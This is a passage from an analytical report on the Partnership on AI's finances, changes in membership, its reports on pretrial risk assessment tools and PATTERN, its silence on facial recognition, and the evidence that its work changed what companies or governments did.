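### Wired's estimate and Baidu's departure

Before PAI filed that return, outsiders had to guess what companies paid. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) used PAI's projected 2019 revenue of $8.1 million and its 23 company members to suggest that each contributed in the "low to mid six figures". Dividing the revenue by the number of companies gives about $350,000 each.

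PAI reported $6.1 million for 2019, less than projected, which lowers the average to about $267,000 per company. Both totals include money from foundations, so each figure is an upper limit on what companies paid on average.

The 2020 list suggests that Wired's average was of the right order of magnitude, since $400,000 was the most common amount. But payments varied widely. Accenture gave $60,000, and ten of the 23 companies, including OpenAI, Salesforce and McKinsey, are not listed as contributors. Some may have paid in another year, and PAI may have asked others for little or nothing.

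Wired made its estimate because Baidu, the only Chinese company in PAI, had just left. When Baidu joined in 2018, PAI called it the beginning of its "entrance into China", but no other Chinese company joined. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, Baidu said it left because of financial constraints. Baidu also said that it shared PAI's vision and was discussing whether to renew its membership.

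Cost alone seems unlikely to explain Baidu's departure, because the company had revenue of $15.4 billion in 2019. Worsening relations between the United States and China are a plausible alternative. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Wired that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. Nothing in Baidu's statement suggests a quarrel over PAI's recommendations or who controlled them. PAI would not discuss how much Baidu had paid, but if the amount was near the average, PAI lost perhaps 4% of its income.

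### Changes in membership

PAI's January 2020 member list has 23 companies, about 20 academic groups and about 50 nonprofits. The nonprofits included Access Now and Amnesty International, but also two public broadcasters, the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, and the BSA Foundation, which a software industry trade group set up. The nonprofit majority therefore did not mean that most members were critics.

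By February 2021 the number of companies had fallen by six, to 17. One of the six, the New York Times, had not left, but PAI had moved it to a new category for media organisations. Baidu's exit presumably accounts for another. PAI gave no public explanation for the rest. The fall does not fit the simple claim that companies crowded out everyone else, though a few large donors can have more influence than many small ones.

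Access Now, Amnesty International and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, were also missing from the February 2021 list. Access Now had published its reasons for leaving, but the other two don't appear to have explained their absence publicly. VentureBeat still counted Amnesty as a member in October 2020, so Amnesty may have left soon after Access Now, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

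The available evidence suggests that UNI Global Union is unlikely to have left PAI in protest. In January 2020 one of its directors, Christina Colclough, described PAI's meetings as "invaluable spaces", though PAI chose the quotation for its own publication. The union may have left because a member of staff moved on or because it had other priorities.

Membership lists are not always reliable. VentureBeat named Human Rights Watch as a member in October 2020, but PAI's January 2020 list does not include it.

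In February 2021, about four months after Access Now resigned, the Partnership still included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the AI Now Institute, all of which were willing to criticize technology companies.

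## What the Partnership published and whether companies changed

PAI's publications are easier to check than its meetings because they are public. PAI took a fairly strong position on pretrial risk assessment tools, which its founders did not sell, but no position on facial recognition, which several of them sold.

### California's bail law and the draft statement

In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a law to abolish cash bail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained that the law would require every county to use a risk assessment tool to class each arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a crime that endangers the public. The Judicial Council of California (2018), which makes rules for the state's courts, proposed two rules for applying the law and invited comments by 14 December.

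That November, according to The Intercept, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab objected to this draft. They had concluded from their own research that courts should not use the tools at all, and one of them feared that the draft would "validate" the tools by implying that better data could fix them. Ito gave risk scores for bail as his example when he complained that PAI watered down the lab's objections. The draft does not seem to be public, and the emails do not show who wrote the passages the researchers disliked or why.

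PAI members also commented separately. EFF urged the council to restrict the tools, and Human Rights Watch sent *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules 4.10 and 4.40* (2018). The AI Now Institute and several civil rights groups signed *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), by Upturn and others. This coalition argued that a score can show only that a defendant resembles a riskier group, not whether that person needs to be in jail.

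### How far the 2019 report went

In April 2019 PAI published its first research report, the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. It sets ten minimum requirements for these tools. PAI did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten.

The first requirement concerns data. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime, but the tools are trained on arrest records, which partly reflect policing. For example, police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than they arrest white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. PAI wrote that developers would need to correct the data using a second source, such as surveys of crime victims, and then show that the correction had worked, but it knew of no tool that did this.

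Better data would not remove every difficulty, because definitions of fairness conflict. One definition, calibration within groups, requires a tool's scores to be equally accurate for each race, so that, for example, 60% of the people given a 60% chance of reoffending do reoffend, whatever their race. Another requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly predicted to do so, whatever their group. With criminal justice data, a tool generally cannot satisfy both. PAI concluded that choosing between them is partly a question of law, policy and ethics, which partly answers the complaint that its draft had treated the issue as purely technical.

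Judges can also misread a score. They might assume that the highest category on a five-point scale means a risk of at least 80%. PAI cited a study of one such tool in which only 35% of the defendants in that category missed court or were rearrested before trial. PAI wanted tools to give separate scores for those two outcomes and to show how uncertain each score was. It also called for training for users, independent audits, public access to the data and code, and records that would let defendants challenge a score.

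Ochigame dismissed as a meek concession the point that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention without an individual hearing. This point appears almost word for word in the report's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). The release also advised policymakers either to avoid the tools in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet the ten requirements. Ochigame leaves out this considerably stronger advice. The report also recommended comparing the tools with other possible reforms, not only with cash bail.

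The Media Lab researchers still had reason to be dissatisfied, because a list of requirements for "responsible deployment" implies that courts could use the tools once developers had fixed them, the approach the researchers had rejected. PAI's members disagreed about whether any tool could be good enough to justify detention without a hearing, and the report left that question open.

### Who took credit and who agreed

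PAI stated that 30 to 40 partner organisations had suggested or written parts of the report, but that nobody should read it as the view of any particular member. Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed. Bloomberg Law nevertheless headlined an article that day *Major Tech Firms Come Out Against Police Use of AI Algorithms* (2019). The companies thus got credit for a position that PAI had expressly not attributed to them, a small example of the legitimation that critics had described.

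Journalists also disagreed about how strong the report was. VentureBeat reported that PAI had declared the algorithms unfit to automate bail decisions, but noted that the report named no companies and assessed no particular jurisdiction. Vanian (2019), in *Law Enforcement Shouldn’t Rely Entirely on A.I*, interpreted the report to mean that AI was useful but limited. Peter Eckersley, PAI's research director, told Vanian that members did not oppose such technology in criminal justice. Courts could, for example, use it to identify a defendant who might miss a hearing because they had no car, and then offer them a lift.

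Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation behind a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, welcomed the report within days. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with PAI's principles and continued to promote validated risk assessments, but did not mention PAI's view that no existing tool met all the principles. Upturn, which had criticised the tools in its comments to the Judicial Council, also praised the report, and its analyst Logan Koepke said that no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. The report seems to have avoided the main point on which Arnold Ventures and Upturn disagreed, since both could endorse it.

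### What became of S.B. 10

A referendum forced by the bail bond industry put S.B. 10 on hold in January 2019, three months before PAI's report. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California also opposed it, partly because of racial bias in the risk assessment tools, HuffPost reported. PAI's report may have given opponents useful arguments, but the bail industry's campaign is a much simpler explanation for the referendum.

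A California law prompted PAI's report, but the state's courts did not follow the report's advice to avoid risk assessment tools. An earlier count by PPIC, a research institute, found that 49 of the state's 58 counties used them alongside bail. All 58 courts now do so, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), and 37 counties use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment. Programmes outside Los Angeles produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025. Judges consider the scores along with other information. There is no good evidence that the courts met PAI's ten requirements for using the tools.

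### The PATTERN brief

PAI returned to the subject during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told federal prisons which factors to consider when moving inmates to home confinement. One was an inmate's score on PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will be rearrested. Anyone who scored above the lowest level of risk would not get priority. An earlier version of the tool had placed 30% of white men but only 7% of Black men at that level, according to PAI's annual report for 2020.

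*Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* (Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova, 2020), a brief written for PAI, argued that the score counted the risk of arrest for minor offences as a danger to the public. PATTERN's developers had not designed it for early transfers to home confinement, and it took no account of illnesses that make COVID-19 more dangerous. The brief opposed this use of PATTERN but allowed that it might still help prisons choose rehabilitation programmes. PAI again stated that the brief did not reflect the views of any member.

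The brief was plainer than the 2019 report, perhaps because three researchers wrote it without needing dozens of organisations to agree. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020) had already raised "grave concerns" about PATTERN on 3 April, nearly four weeks earlier.

### Silence on facial recognition

PAI held workshops on facial recognition from September 2019 to January 2020 and then published *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*. The paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether a face matches one stored face, from identification, which searches a whole database for a match. It also describes how design choices, such as how similar two faces must be to count as a match, affect the results. It gives policymakers a list of questions to ask about a system but treats recommendations on using the technology as "out of the scope".

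Access Now and Amnesty International both praised the project in *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), PAI's announcement of the paper, even though they wanted restrictions on the technology. Amnesty's Anna Bacciarelli said that PAI's meetings had been critical to Amnesty's analysis of facial recognition. Access Now welcomed the definitions but was already asking in February for red lines, which PAI had not given it by October.

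Even a neutral explainer can slightly favour one side. PAI cited San Francisco's face recognition ban, which had accidentally made city employees' iPhones illegal, to show why policymakers needed to understand the technology. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers need schooling on face recognition, say subject-matter experts* took PAI's message to be that governments' ignorance was producing ill-informed or needlessly harmful laws. That message suits a company facing a ban, though the iPhone mistake was real and a better-drafted ban would have avoided it.

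Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI judged each subject separately, according to where it could have the most impact, and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance". This is not a very persuasive reason for its silence on facial recognition. PAI's members included Amazon and Microsoft, two of the best-known vendors, so it had better access to the relevant companies than it had on pretrial tools. Xiang had said that PAI chose criminal justice for its first report because people's liberty was at stake, and liberty is also at stake when police use facial recognition to identify a suspect.

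### The pauses of June 2020

Three founders did change their conduct four months after PAI's explainer. IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition. Two days later Amazon paused police use of its Rekognition product for a year, and the next day Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law on it. These were the most costly changes by founders in this period, because they meant giving up customers, at least for a time.

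PAI has a weak claim to credit for the 2020 pauses in face-recognition sales to police. The companies announced them during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and Reuters' *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand* (2020) connected them with those protests. Civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors had also urged it to stop, according to Fortune (2020). The ACLU had embarrassed Amazon in 2018 by showing that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mug shots, and it said the pause followed more than two years of its advocacy. The ACLU belonged to PAI but ran this campaign outside it. Lyons did not mention the pauses among the examples of corporate change that VentureBeat printed in October 2020, although they would have been far more impressive than the ones she gave.

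Amazon extended its pause in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date, the Associated Press reported. In June 2024 Biometric Update still described the pause as indefinite, and reported that Microsoft barred US police from using its technology. A former Amazon employee claimed in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition to UK police, but Amazon said it did not let police use the face comparison feature. When the FBI confirmed that it was using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the pause had only ever covered police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*.

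### Whether PAI was firm only where its founders had nothing to sell

Ochigame argued that PAI could easily make its concession on pretrial tools because none of its major companies sold them, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger facial recognition market. Ochigame made this argument in December 2019, two months before PAI published an explainer on facial recognition that took no position. The explainer is therefore stronger evidence for the argument than it would be if the argument had come afterwards.

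But two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and PATTERN adds little evidence because it came from the same line of research as the 2019 report. Other explanations are also plausible. The experts PAI consulted were nearly unanimous that pretrial tools were not ready to justify detention without a hearing, whereas its members were deeply divided over facial recognition. Facial recognition also has uses as different as unlocking a phone and searching a crowd, which makes it harder to cover in a single recommendation.

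Neither reason fully rules out Ochigame's explanation. Members disagreed about facial recognition partly because some of them sold it. PAI could have avoided the problem of varied uses by addressing only police use, as Amazon and Microsoft did that June.

PAI sometimes gave advice about its founders' own products. In June 2020 it published 12 principles for labelling manipulated media, written with First Draft for the designers of social media platforms. Facebook, one of PAI's founders, was an obvious target for this advice, but a platform can improve its labels without dropping a product. A modest version of Ochigame's argument therefore fits the evidence best. PAI was willing to suggest improvements to its founders' products, but none of the work it highlighted in its annual report for 2020 included a call for them to stop selling one.

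### Other work from 2019 to 2021

PAI also recommended that governments create special visas for AI researchers. Its ABOUT ML guidance on documenting machine learning systems was meant to help outsiders learn how developers built and tested them. PAI drew six recommendations from the deepfake detection competition it had overseen. In November 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures.

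The table sorts this work by the evidence that it had any effect outside PAI. "None given" means that neither Lyons's 2020 interview nor PAI's annual report for that year included an example.

| Output | Cited by government | Adopted by a founder | Costly to a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa recommendations | None given | Not applicable | No, since they would make hiring easier |
| ABOUT ML | Yes | None given | Mainly staff time |
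| Deepfake detection and media labelling | None given | Facebook and Microsoft joined the competition | Probably little |
| AI Incident Database | None given | None given | Possible embarrassment |

The government citation is less impressive than PAI suggested. In its annual report, PAI wrote that the "National Security Council" had cited ABOUT ML as a model, but it linked to recommendations by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress. Horvitz, PAI's chair, was one of the commissioners, so the citation was not fully independent of PAI.

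The database could be useful even if no company credits it. A product manager can search it for "translate" and find the case of a man whom police reportedly arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Reading about the case could prevent a similar mistake, but PAI did not report that any manager had used the database this way.

Most of the items under "impact" in the same annual report are things PAI did itself, such as publishing papers, holding workshops and appointing a fellow. The commission's citation is the only clear case of someone else acting on PAI's work.

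### Later claims of adoption

PAI has since produced better evidence. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes 16 case studies of how organisations applied its Synthetic Media Framework, a set of recommended practices for creating and sharing AI-generated media. Two founders, Meta and Microsoft, each supplied one, as did OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS. Supporters of the framework had to produce a case study, which is more than PAI's tenets had ever required of members. Readers can now see what the two founders say they do, whereas in 2020 Lyons would not name the companies that PAI had influenced.

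However, the case studies come from the framework's supporters, and one of the 16 is PAI's own. They cannot show what Meta or Microsoft would have done without the framework, because elections and public concern about deepfakes gave both companies other reasons to label AI-generated media. A stronger test would compare supporters with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the framework appeared. Leibowicz's interviews don't provide this comparison because they record participants' opinions of the process, not what happened to their products.

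PAI also listed citations by five US government bodies in 2024, including the Department of Labor, the State Department and the standards agency NIST. These citations are easier to verify than a company's account of itself. They do not show that any company has changed a product, though they could matter for companies later if PAI's guidance became part of binding rules.

The *Annual Report 2025* mostly describes new publications, events, committees and partners. It does not identify any founder that changed a product because of PAI's guidance.
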